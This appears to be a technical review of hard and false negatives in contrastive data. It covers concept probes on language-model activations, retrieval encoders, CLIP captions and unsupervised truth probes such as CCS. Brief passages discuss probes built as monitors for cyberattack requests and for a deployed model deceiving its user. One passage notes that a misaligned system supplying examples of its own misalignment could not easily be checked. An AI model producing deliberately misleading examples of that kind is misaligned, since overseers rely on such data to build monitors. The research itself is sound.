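$$w_c-\bar w=\left(\mu_c^{+}-\mu^{-}\right)-\left(\bar\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}\right)=\mu_c^{+}-\bar\mu^{+}$$

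The result is the direction she would get by using the positives of all the concepts as negatives. GPT-4o mini wrote all those positives under the same prompt, so the effects of its writing style and of forcing a concept into the text largely cancel. She also needs no new text.

Genre may be another clue that separates positives from negatives. Wu and colleagues describe the negatives as 70% text, 15% code and 15% maths, whereas a code concept has only code instructions among its positives. With that mixture, a detector that recognized only code would score $0.85+0.15/2=0.925$ on a code concept. However, the number of training texts suggests a different arrangement. Each set of 500 concepts has 36,216 texts, of which 36,000 are positives. The remaining 216 are negatives, which would fit a separate set of 72 for each of the three genres. If each concept used the set for its own genre, this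 clue would disappear.

### Hard negatives from words with two meanings

Wu and colleagues built their hard negatives only for testing. They had GPT-4o mini list up to ten common words related to a concept and look for another meaning of each. For rental services, it might list "deposit", which can also mean a layer of sediment. The model then checked that the other meaning had no overlap with the concept, and answered an instruction using the word in that sense without mentioning the concept. A text about river deposits should not activate a detector for rental services, but it might activate one that responds to the word "deposit".

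The method works only where suitable words exist. The instructions told GPT-4o mini to return nothing for very broad concepts and specific technical terms, so these have few hard negatives or none. The method also tests only for confusion between two meanings of the same word, not for confusion between anger and grief or between flattery and sincere praise. The strict overlap check keeps the labels reliable but also removes the closest neighbours.

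Hard negatives have little effect on the published scores. The test set has about 76 texts per concept, of which 36 are positives, 36 are random negatives and about 4 are hard negatives. The AUROC for a concept is therefore roughly

$$\frac{36\,A_{\text{random}}+4\,A_{\text{hard}}}{40},$$

where $A_{\text{random}}$ and $A_{\text{hard}}$ are the AUROCs against each kind of negative. A detector that is perfect on random negatives and no better than chance on hard ones scores 0.95, which is higher than every average in the table above. A detector that did nothing but distinguish GPT-4o mini's writing from Gemma's would have exactly this profile, because GPT-4o mini wrote the hard negatives as well as the positives.

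Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, report separate scores for hard negatives on ten of the concepts. They compared three detectors on the larger Gemma model. An activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations, scored 0.877 on all negatives but only 0.756 on the hard ones. The sparse autoencoder scored 0.704 and 0.693. Their own agent, a language model with tools for searching stored activations and computing directions, scored 0.892 and 0.856.

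Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that the oracle relies partly on surface cues. The agent held up better, possibly because of its negatives. For each concept, it wrote 25 minimal-pair sentences and took the difference in means, so both sides came from the same model and used closely matched words. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause because it doesn't include a difference-in-means direction computed with random negatives.

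The sample is also small, with 2 to 8 hard negatives per concept and 48 across the ten concepts. If a concept has only two and one outscores every positive, that concept's AUROC drops by 0.5 and the ten-concept average by 0.05, which is half the gap between the agent and the oracle. It is also unclear what these texts test. Balasubramanian and Feizi describe them as close in topic, such as code that handles data structures but never mentions the JSON format, whereas Wu and colleagues published prompts for generating texts that use a word in an unrelated sense.

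### Hard negatives for a working monitor

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Training them required negatives close in meaning to those requests. Legitimate security work resembles an attack in vocabulary and often in method, so random negatives would leave the most likely false alarms out of the training data.

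They trained on three kinds of negatives. The first was ordinary short prompts from user traffic and from Gemini's training data. The second was harmless security questions that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked. Security experts chose and labelled these. The third was synthetic conversations on security topics that could be building up to an attack but never become malicious. Using experts matters because a generator that tries to write a harmless example close to an attack may produce a false negative, in this case a real attack labelled harmless.

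The table shows how often three detectors wrongly flagged each kind of negative in testing, and how often they missed short attacks. The chosen probe averages its scores over short stretches of text and takes the highest average.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Security questions | Harmless conversations | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 11.48% | 8.58% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 8.20% | 13.69% |
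| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 0.3% | 14.09% | 19.67% | 8.58% |

The chosen probe raised about ten times as many false alarms on security questions as on ordinary prompts, even though its training data included such questions. A test with only ordinary prompts would have missed this difference and ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash above the probe, although the probe does better on hard negatives. The rates for conversations are less certain because they are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a set of 61 conversations. The chosen probe and the linear probe would then differ by only two conversations.

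Kramár and colleagues trained on traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another. The ordinary prompts in the test were all coding prompts, which makes the test harder because code is closer to cybersecurity than most of what people ask a chatbot.

### Few positives and many negatives

A language model can quickly generate many examples of a concept it can write about freely, so their number rarely matters. Wu and colleagues varied the training set for one of their methods from 6 to 144 texts and found that the scores levelled off. But real positives are scarce when the concept is a rare event, such as a deployed model deceiving its user. A researcher may then have five real positives and thousands of negatives.

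Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that it is usually a mistake to discard most of the negatives to balance the two classes. They trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty. With one to ten positives, training on many negatives made better use of each positive, on average, than balanced training. Probes on larger models also needed fewer positives.

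A short calculation for difference-in-means suggests why. If activations vary by $\sigma^2$ within each class along some axis, the variance of the estimated direction along that axis is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n^{+}}+\frac{1}{n^{-}}\right).$$

Five positives and five negatives give a variance of $0.4\,\sigma^2$, while five positives and 5,000 negatives give almost the same variance as ten of each, $0.2\,\sigma^2$. More negatives can't reduce it below $0.2\,\sigma^2$, because the remaining error comes from the positives. They also can't correct a bias, so if all 5,000 are on the wrong subject, the researcher gets a precise estimate of the wrong direction.

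Logistic regression needs an adjustment when the classes are very unequal. In the ideal case, changing the ratio of positives to negatives affects only the offset $b$, which shifts from its value for balanced classes by the logarithm of the ratio. With 5 positives and 5,000 negatives, the shift is $\ln(0.001)\approx-6.9$. The ranking of the texts and the AUROC stay the same, but a cut-off at a probability of 0.5 would flag almost nothing. The researcher has to set the cut-off on other data or give the positives more weight in training.

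She can also ask a language model for more positives that resemble the real ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that this can help about as much as doubling the number of real positives, but that adding too many makes the probe worse. One likely reason is that the generated texts dominate the average $\mu^{+}$. If she adds five generated positives to five real ones, each group contributes half of $\mu^{+}$. If she adds 95, the real positives contribute only 5%, so authorship again nearly coincides with the label, and the direction mostly represents the difference between the generator's version of spam and real ordinary messages.

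Repetition is another likely reason. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes a human review of generated spam that found some examples highly similar to one another. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, but the paper points out that a model may struggle to write varied examples of a behaviour at the edge of its abilities. If an advanced misaligned system were the only source of examples of its own misalignment, people could not easily check their quality. These concerns apply most to the rare behaviours for which researchers would most want extra positives.

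### False alarms when the concept is rare

A balanced test set can make a detector look much more useful than it will be in practice. Suppose that 1% of texts contain the concept, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 10,000 texts, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 positives and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 negatives. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that really have the concept, is

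$$\frac{90}{90+495}\approx 15\%.$$

On a balanced test set, the same detector has a precision of about 95%. Its AUROC is the same in both cases, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common each class is.

Wu and colleagues checked for this problem by adding 3,600 negatives to each test, which reduced the positives to about 1%. They measured F1, which combines precision with the share of positives detected. The order of the methods changed little, although the pairwise method fell substantially. The check helps compare methods, but the false-alarm rate of any one detector still depends on the negatives in the data it is used on.

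Kramár and colleagues took this into account when they set their cut-offs. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard negatives a weight of 2. A made-up mix of traffic shows why hard negatives might get the lowest weight. Suppose 10,000 short prompts include 10 attacks, 200 harmless security questions (the hard negatives) and 9,790 ordinary prompts. At the rates in the table, the chosen probe would flag about 9 attacks, 13 security questions and 69 ordinary prompts. Its precision would be about 10%, and most of the false alarms would come from ordinary prompts, even though a security question is about ten times as likely as an ordinary prompt to cause one.

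## Hard and false negatives when a representation is being trained

In all the methods above, the researcher reads a direction from the model's activations without changing them. Other methods use generated negatives to train the representation itself. Search engines, for instance, use an encoder, a network that turns each text into a single vector, its embedding. They then rank passages by how similar each one's embedding is to the query's. Training moves the query's embedding closer to those of passages that answer it (the positives) and away from those of passages that don't (the negatives).

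For the query "When did Norway adopt its constitution?", a hard negative might be a passage that describes the constitution without saying when it was adopted. A false negative is a passage that gives the date but is labeled negative.

### The most similar negative pushes hardest

The usual training objective is the InfoNCE loss. Let $s^{+}$ be the similarity between the query and its positive, and $s_1,\dots,s_K$ the similarities between the query and $K$ negatives. The loss is

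$$L=-\log p^{+},\qquad p^{+}=\frac{e^{s^{+}/\tau}}{e^{s^{+}/\tau}+\sum_{k}e^{s_k/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ is a constant that the researcher chooses. Let $p_k$ be the same fraction with $e^{s_k/\tau}$ on top, so that $p^{+}$ and all the $p_k$ add up to 1. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k}=\frac{p_k}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s^{+}}=-\frac{1-p^{+}}{\tau}.$$

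Training therefore pushes each negative away from the query in proportion to its $p_k$, which grows exponentially with similarity. The table shows an example with $\tau=0.1$.

| Text | Similarity | $e^{s/\tau}$ | Share $p$ | Derivative of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 2,981 | 0.731 | −2.69 |
| Hard negative | 0.7 | 1,097 | 0.269 | 2.69 |
| Random negative | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.0007 | 0.007 |

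The hard negative gets about 400 times as strong a push as the random one. At a temperature of $\tau=1$, the ratio would be only 1.8.

Training pushes a hard negative away from the query just as strongly when the passage actually answers the query. A false negative with a similarity of 0.1 would do little harm by comparison. False negatives are also more common among hard negatives than among random ones, because a search for passages similar to the query tends to find relevant ones, while a random passage from a large collection almost never answers the query.

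Suppose the false negative nearly duplicates the positive and also has a similarity of 0.8. Each then has a share of almost exactly 0.5, and the pull on the positive nearly cancels the push on the false negative. The encoder can lower the loss only by exaggerating the small difference between them, such as a turn of phrase.

### Writing negatives or finding them

*Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2024) used GPT-4 to write entire training examples. GPT-4 first brainstormed search tasks, then wrote a query, a positive and a hard negative for each. The prompt described the hard negative as a document that "only appears relevant to the query".

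Later methods give the generator more information. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) gives GPT-5 the query, the positive and an existing negative, and asks for a new passage that is similar in wording but irrelevant or contradictory. *PETRA* (2026), which adapts search models to petroleum engineering, asks for passages on the same topic that contain logical or semantic errors. A second pass rejects any that duplicate the query or accidentally answer it. Passages with errors are awkward negatives, though. If the positive dates Norway's constitution to 1814 and the negative dates it to 1841, the encoder must have learned the right year or use some other clue to tell them apart.

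Another option is to search a collection for real passages instead of generating them. In *Gecko* (2024), a language model writes the query, an embedding model retrieves the nearest passages, and the language model scores them to choose a positive and a hard negative. Both passages come from the same collection, so a model can't tell them apart by whether a language model wrote them. *Arctic-Embed* (2024) also took negatives from a collection and used a language model only to write queries, because generated negatives were worse than retrieved ones.

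*Don't Retrieve, Generate* (Sinha, 2025) directly compared generated hard negatives with retrieved ones. Sinha asked four language models for five hard negatives per query, trained DistilBERT, a small encoder, on the results, and tested it on ten datasets from BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks. Performance was measured by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results. The generated negatives from all four models together gave an average of 0.292, compared with 0.359 for negatives from BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and 0.366 for negatives from a neural ranking model. Adding generated negatives to either the BM25 or the neural ranker's negatives gave worse results than using those negatives alone.

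Sinha found that nearly all the generated passages were extremely similar to the query and the positive, whereas the negatives from the collection covered a wide range. He suggests that some of the generated passages were nearly false negatives and that the encoder needed more variety. The fact that only the negatives were machine-written may also have contributed. The study is small, with one encoder and a single pass through the training data, and it used no filter like the one in *PETRA*.

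The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) reports a 2025 argument against using synthetic data in narrow fields unless real data are very scarce. *PETRA* generated data for a narrow field, but stopped when its validation scores levelled off, after using about 2% of its text collection for the generated negatives.

### Relabelling false negatives

Real passages can also be mislabelled. For MS MARCO, a large and widely used training set, people looked at a few search results per query and marked the relevant ones. Researchers then treat every other passage in the collection as a negative, even if no one has read it.

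*Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to look for false negatives in seven training sets. GPT-4o-mini checked every query, and the more expensive GPT-4o rechecked the queries where GPT-4o-mini had found a false negative. GPT-4o confirmed at least one for 326,301 of the 485,823 MS MARCO queries (67%, although the paper's text gives 56%). The share was 33% for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and about 3% for SciDocsRR, a set of scientific papers. Each MS MARCO query has about 25 negatives, and most affected queries have one or two false ones, so very roughly 4 to 7% of the individual negatives are false.

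They tried three remedies and compared the average nDCG@10 on 16 BEIR datasets for two encoders.

| Treatment of false negatives | E5-base (110 million parameters) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 0.508 | 0.504 |
| Discard the whole query | 0.506 | not reported |
| Remove only the false negatives | 0.511 | 0.502 |
| Relabel them as positives | 0.515 | 0.518 |

Removing the false negatives made almost no difference, although the gradient might suggest a large benefit. Most of the gain came from relabelling them, which also gives the encoder new positives. These results support correcting the labels, but they are weak evidence that false negatives did much harm to training. For E5-base, the gain from relabelling was larger on the seven datasets whose subject matter was absent from training, where its score rose from 0.425 to 0.445. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.441 to 0.454 on those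 seven, about the same gain as on all 16.

*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did the relabelling with open models. For each passage, the judge first copies a snippet that helps answer the query, or reports that there is none. It then ranks the snippets by how directly they answer the query. A negative whose snippet ranks above the original positive's becomes a positive. A negative whose snippet ranks lower is removed from the dataset, and one without a snippet remains a negative. With Qwen3-32B as the judge and ten negatives per query, an average of 1.6 became positives and 2.2 were removed. E5-base's score rose from 0.508 to 0.521.

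Their separate test of removal and relabelling on E5-base is unreliable. The scores for relabelling alone match, to three decimals on all 16 datasets, those that Thakur and colleagues had published for removing the false negatives found by GPT-4o-mini. Such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A second, larger encoder, whose results don't have this problem, scored 0.546 with neither step, 0.547 with removal alone, 0.551 with relabelling alone and 0.554 with both.

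A weak judge can make the data worse. The smaller Qwen3-8B relabeled 31% of the negatives as positives and removed another 39%. E5-base trained on the result scored 0.501, lower than when it was trained on the original data. The share of negatives judged false therefore depends heavily on the judge.

Even the better judges agree only moderately with people. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Qwen3-32B on samples from queries where the judge had found at least one false negative. Some disagreements are the judge's mistakes. For a query about which of two named titles is a food magazine, GPT-4o accepted passages about other food magazines. In another case the original label was wrong. The query was about when the National Hockey League began, and the positive contained the founding date of one of its teams, while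 a supposed negative contained the right year.

*PIXELRAG* (2026), which searches screenshots of web pages, has a language model try to answer the query from each candidate negative rather than judge the candidate's relevance. It removes any candidate that yields a correct answer.

### Label noise in theory

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise*, analyse training in which two examples with the same class label form a positive pair. They assume $C$ equally common classes. Each label is wrong with probability $\gamma$, whatever the example looks like, and a wrong label is equally likely to name any of the other classes. With $\varepsilon=\gamma C/(C-1)$, the expected loss on the noisy labels is

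$$\tilde R=(1-\varepsilon)^2R+\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^2\right]\Delta R,$$

where $R$ is the expected loss with correct labels and $\Delta R$ the expected loss when the two members of a positive pair are unrelated. For ten classes and 20% wrong labels, $\varepsilon$ is 0.22, so the unrelated pairs already have a weight of about 40%.

If $\Delta R$ were the same for every encoder, the encoder best on the noisy labels would also be best on the correct ones, as long as $\gamma$ is below $(C-1)/C$. With InfoNCE, $\Delta R$ depends on the encoder, so this is no longer guaranteed, though training may still find the best encoder. Cui and colleagues propose an extra loss term that makes $\Delta R$ constant in the limit of many positives and negatives.

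The theorem doesn't cover false hard negatives, because it assumes that negatives are drawn at random from all the data, regardless of label. Under that assumption, wrong labels do harm only by creating false positives. Hard-negative searches instead choose passages that are similar to the query, and the resulting errors depend strongly on what the passages contain.

### Negatives that give themselves away

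A correctly labelled negative can also teach the wrong thing, as researchers found with CLIP, a family of models that embed images and captions in a shared space. To test whether these models understand how the parts of a scene fit together, researchers paired each image with its caption and a hard negative. They made the negatives with rules, such as swapping two words, which produced captions like "The grass is eating the horse."

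In *SUGARCREPE*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that a model can reject many of these captions without the image. They used one model that rates how plausible a sentence is and another that checks grammar, and had each choose the caption it scored higher. On nine of ten existing test tasks, this beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

Their replacement test has 7,512 examples. ChatGPT rewrote each caption into a fluent, sensible one that should no longer fit the image. The researchers then removed false negatives by hand, since a change such as "child" to "girl" may leave the caption true. Finally, they selected examples so that the negative scored higher than the positive on plausibility and grammar as often as it scored lower. Both text-only models now score about 50%, which is chance, but the selection guaranteed this because it used those same two models. People wrote the positives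 and ChatGPT wrote the negatives, so a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's phrasing might still do better than chance.

The flaws also affected training. Hsieh and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP with word-swap negatives gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning without them, but the gap was much larger on the old kind of word-swap test (94.5% versus 68.8%) than on the swaps in the new test (76.2% versus 70.8%). Most of the apparent improvement probably came from learning to spot odd sentences.

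The new test left out negation, because the word "no" or "not" would reveal which caption was the negative. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested negation with questions in which the correct caption may also contain one. They built the captions from templates and had Llama 3.1 paraphrase them. With four options per question, most CLIP models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best result was 39%. On one image set, the original CLIP got 82% of the questions right when the correct caption only stated what was present, but 3% when it only stated what was absent.

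One of the models tested, ConCLIP, had been trained on negations made from templates. It gave captions of the form "this image includes A but not B" nearly the same embedding whatever A and B were, so it had apparently learned the template. Fine-tuning CLIP on millions of synthetic captions with negation worked better, although the paper gives the gain in accuracy as 28% in one place and 40% in another.

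### What carries over to probes

Probes can exploit implausible negatives, as CLIP did, because activations also reflect how odd a sentence is. A researcher can run a plausibility scorer and a grammar checker on the texts before computing activations. The judges that relabel search passages could also look for false negatives in a probing dataset, though a weak judge could add errors there too.

Hard negatives also have extra influence in logistic regression, but not in difference-in-means. For a text with activation $h$, label $y$ (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative) and predicted probability $p$, the derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is $(p-y)h$. The coefficient on $h$ is therefore 18 times as large for a false negative with $p=0.9$ as for an easy negative with $p=0.05$. In difference-in-means, each of the $n^{-}$ negatives has the same weight, $1/n^{-}$, however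 similar it is to the positives.

The main difference between training an encoder and training a probe is that a false negative can damage the encoder itself. It changes the network's weights, which can shift the embeddings of unrelated texts and affect every later use. Training a probe changes only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the activations the same, so false negatives distort only what the researcher reads from the activations, and she can easily correct the labels and refit the probe. Sinha's finding about near-identical negatives may not apply to probes either, because an encoder has to organise a whole range of texts, whereas a probe for one concept benefits from negatives that match the positives in everything except that concept.

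Some theory supports the idea that a linear probe can tolerate wrong labels. In *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) studied image encoders trained without labels, by matching altered versions of the same image. They proved that a linear layer on top of such a representation can learn the correct classes with little interference from noisy labels. The proof assumes that each class consists of compact, clearly separate groups, and that the label errors are Gaussian noise or random flips. Language models learn their activations differently, by predicting text. A generator's false negatives are also unlikely to be random, because it will most often make mistakes on texts that come close to having the concept.

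## What pairing examples changes

Most ways of generating contrastive data produce examples in pairs, such as a text and its rewrite or two answers to one question. Researchers often subtract the activations within each pair and then average the differences, as Panickssery and colleagues did with answer letters. These differences may seem to contain something that two separate averages lack. But with $n$ positives and $n$ negatives,

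$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{+}-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{-}=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}.$$

The order of the negatives doesn't affect their sum, so every way of pairing the same examples gives the same direction. In the first worked example, the positive reviews are A $(3,4)$ and B $(2,2)$, and the negative reviews are C $(1,1)$ and D $(0,1)$. Pairing A with C and B with D gives the differences $(2,3)$ and $(2,1)$. Pairing A with D and B with C gives $(3,3)$ and $(1,1)$. Both sets average to $(2,2)$.

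The identity holds only for plain averages. If a method rescales each difference to the same length before averaging, the result depends on how the texts are paired. For difference-in-means, pairing matters only because it changes which texts the researcher collects.

### Shared content cancels

If the generator writes an angry letter and a calm letter about the same late train, the train contributes nothing to the difference in means. The same is true of anything else the letters share, including properties the researcher never thought to measure.

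With independent texts, such properties balance only on average. If a tenth of all letters mention trains and she draws 50 positives and 50 negatives at random, the share that mentions trains will typically differ between the two sides by about 6 percentage points. She can remove this imbalance without pairing the texts by including each topic equally often on both sides, but that balances only the topics, not the details within them.

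Pairing doesn't balance differences that the edit itself introduces. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) describes 625 pairs of harmful and safe statements in which one statement negates the other. If the safe statement had always been the negated one, the word "not" would have identified it. The negated statement is therefore harmful in some pairs and safe in others, so that "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones.

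### The same precision from fewer examples

Suppose that, along some axis, the activations of each class have variance $\sigma^2$ and partners have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the estimated difference in means along that axis is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

For unrelated texts, $\rho$ is zero. With $\sigma^2=1$ and $\rho=0.8$, the variance is $0.4/n$ for pairs and $2/n$ for unrelated texts. With pairs, the researcher therefore needs only a fifth as many examples. For example, 100 pairs give the same precision as 500 positives and 500 unrelated negatives.

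This gain comes from how she collects the texts, so it doesn't contradict the identity. When both partners come from the same source, an unusual source affects both averages equally. Shuffling the partners afterwards doesn't change the direction or its actual precision, but it makes her estimate of that precision wrong. With $\rho=0.8$, a standard error computed from shuffled differences would be about 2.2 times too large. If she estimates the error by resampling, she should therefore draw whole pairs.

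The correlation varies between axes and recipes. For subject matter, it should be high when one text is a close rewrite of the other, and lower when the two are free responses that share only a question.

### Principal components of pair differences

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most, called the top component. Researchers apply it to the differences between paired vectors, hoping that the two examples in each pair differ mainly in the concept. PCA's result depends on how the examples are paired, unlike that of difference-in-means.

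PCA normally begins by subtracting the mean, which can remove the concept. In the first pairing of the reviews, the differences are $(2,3)$ and $(2,1)$, so favourableness differs by 2 in both pairs. Subtracting the mean $(2,2)$ leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, so the top component is length. The researcher can avoid this by skipping the subtraction or reversing the sign of a random half of the differences, which turns the constant difference into variation.

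Even then, the concept has to vary more than everything else. Suppose the class means are 2 apart along the concept axis, with no other variation there, so reversing signs gives the differences a variance of $2^2=4$ along that axis. Topic has a variance of 1.5 within each class and a correlation of 0.8 between matched partners. The table shows the variance of the differences for three ways of pairing.

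| Pairs | Along the concept | Along topic | Top component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched positive and negative | 4 | 0.6 | Concept |
| Random positive with random negative | 4 | 3 | Concept |
| Any two texts, regardless of label | About 2 | 3 | Topic |

In the last row, about half of the pairs contain two examples of the same class, so their differences don't reflect the concept. These pairs dilute the signal, which is probably why the pairwise method in *AxBench* scored 0.712, compared with 0.942 for difference-in-means.

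Well-matched pairs don't guarantee success either. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) computed principal components for nine datasets in which one text of each pair is true and the other false. In Llama-2-7B, the top component for statements about cities classified truth with 99% accuracy at the word that gives the answer. At the full stop, one token later, the activations still encoded truth, but other things varied more. The top component there scored 51% and the second 97%. For comparisons between numbers, also at the full stop, the top component scored 56% and the fourth 94%.

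Their remedy is to look for the axis along which subtracting one partner from the other increases variance most, relative to the individual texts. Subtraction increases the variance of a concept that puts partners on opposite sides, but reduces the variance of topic because partners have similar values for it. At the full stop, this raised accuracy from 51% to 99% for cities and from 56% to 93% for comparisons.

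Pairing examples doesn't help if the paired texts differ in two ways at once. Each question in COPA, a dataset about cause and effect, gives an event and two possible causes or outcomes, one more plausible than the other. The leading direction was no better than chance at identifying the more plausible option. Schouten and Bloem read the texts with the most extreme scores and found that the direction tracked whether an option was pleasant. For example, after a host served dinner, the option in which the guests went hungry scored at one end and the option in which they were gracious scored at the other. The second direction identified the more plausible option 70% of the time.

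A researcher with labels can skip this search, because difference-in-means uses the labels to find the direction. Principal components are more useful when she doesn't know which example in each pair is positive.

### Fitting a probe without labels

Suppose a researcher has a list of yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody has checked. If she appends "Yes" to one copy of each question and "No" to another, exactly one of the two texts is true, although she doesn't know which. Burns and colleagues used this in 2022 to develop contrast-consistent search (CCS), which fits a probe to such pairs without labels. They wanted to find out what a model represents as true, even where people might label the answers wrongly.

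The biggest difference between the two texts is the final word. CCS removes it by normalising the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately. For each group, the researcher subtracts the group's mean activation and divides by its standard deviation. She then trains a linear probe that gives the two texts of question $i$ the probabilities $p_i^{Y}$ and $p_i^{N}$ of being true. The loss is

$$L=\sum_i\left[p_i^{Y}-\left(1-p_i^{N}\right)\right]^2+\min\left\{p_i^{Y},\,p_i^{N}\right\}^2.$$

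The first term measures consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to 1. The second measures confidence and penalises a probe that assigns a probability of 0.5 to every statement.

| $p^{Y}$ | $p^{N}$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

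The probe's final score for a question is the average of $p^{Y}$ and $1-p^{N}$. The loss doesn't determine whether a high score means "true" or "false", so in evaluations the researcher still needs a few labels to choose the reading that gives an accuracy above 50%.

### The pairs do most of the work

The original argument for expecting the probe to find truth relied on the consistency term. However, Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that Burns and colleagues' results hardly depended on it. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) note in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, the top principal component of the normalised differences was 97 to 98% as effective as the probe, without using a consistency term. This suggests that most of the probe's success came from the pairs.

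The algebra helps to explain why PCA does so well. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, consider the scores $X$ and $Y$ of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some axis. After normalisation both have mean zero, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=E[X^2]+E[Y^2]-2E[XY].$$

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the two scores in a pair have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA therefore favours the same properties as the CCS loss. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods gave the same answer to individual questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

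Schouten and Bloem removed one term of the loss at a time on five datasets where CCS normally works. Accuracy was 81 to 100% with only the confidence term and 60 to 70% with only the consistency term. The consistency term is easy to satisfy along an axis where nothing varies, because all the probabilities are then near 0.5 and every pair adds up to about 1. The confidence term pushes the probe towards axes with high variance, which works only if truth is one of those axes.

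### Other properties that satisfy the loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions instead of truth. For example, a probe could output $p^{Y}=1$ and $p^{N}=0$ for questions that mention an animal, and the reverse for those that don't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every pair. The proof shows only that such a probe exists. A linear probe may be unable to express it, and training may not find it.

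They therefore tested what training does find. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. CCS and PCA classified the reviews well on the original prompts, but their accuracy fell to about 50% with the added words. PCA instead separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", and so did CCS from many of its random starting points.

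In a more natural version, the prompt introduces Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and states her opinion of the review, which the researchers assigned to her at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Logistic regression with labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations still encoded the sentiment. But the result doesn't establish that the probe tracks a character's beliefs because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, it may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt.

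Content shared by both texts of a pair cancels only if it has the same effect on the activation in both. "Banana" appears in both texts but does not cancel, which Laurito and colleagues explain by combinations of features. Suppose that the "Yes" and "No" texts differ by 3 along some axis when the prompt contains "Banana", but by only 1 when it contains "Shed". Normalisation subtracts the average difference, 2, and leaves $+1$ for every "Banana" pair and $-1$ for every "Shed" pair, so the added word separates the pairs perfectly.

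### Attempts to repair CCS

Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalisation to remove this effect. They average the two activations of each pair, which largely cancels the differences between the partners. They then cluster the averages and normalise each cluster separately. In the example above, this removes the difference of 3 in the "Banana" cluster and the difference of 1 in the "Shed" cluster, so no trace of the added word remains in either.

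The table gives the accuracy on film reviews for Mistral-7B, a small open model.

| Distraction | Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The repair helps a lot with random words, but the repaired probe still does worse than the probe trained with labels. Across several models, Alice's opinion also distracted the probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. In another test by Farquhar and colleagues, Alice never gives her view of the text in question, but earlier examples show her answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of their CCS probes predicted her wrong answers. Laurito and colleagues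 could not reproduce this result on three other models.

Cluster normalisation doesn't help when the wording of the prompt changes how prominent truth is. Laurito and colleagues tested general claims, many of which are common misconceptions. With either kind of normalisation, PCA was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 79% accurate when the prompt introduced a careful professor. Logistic regression with labels scored 81% with both prompts. Without labels, a researcher can't tell which prompt gives the better probe.

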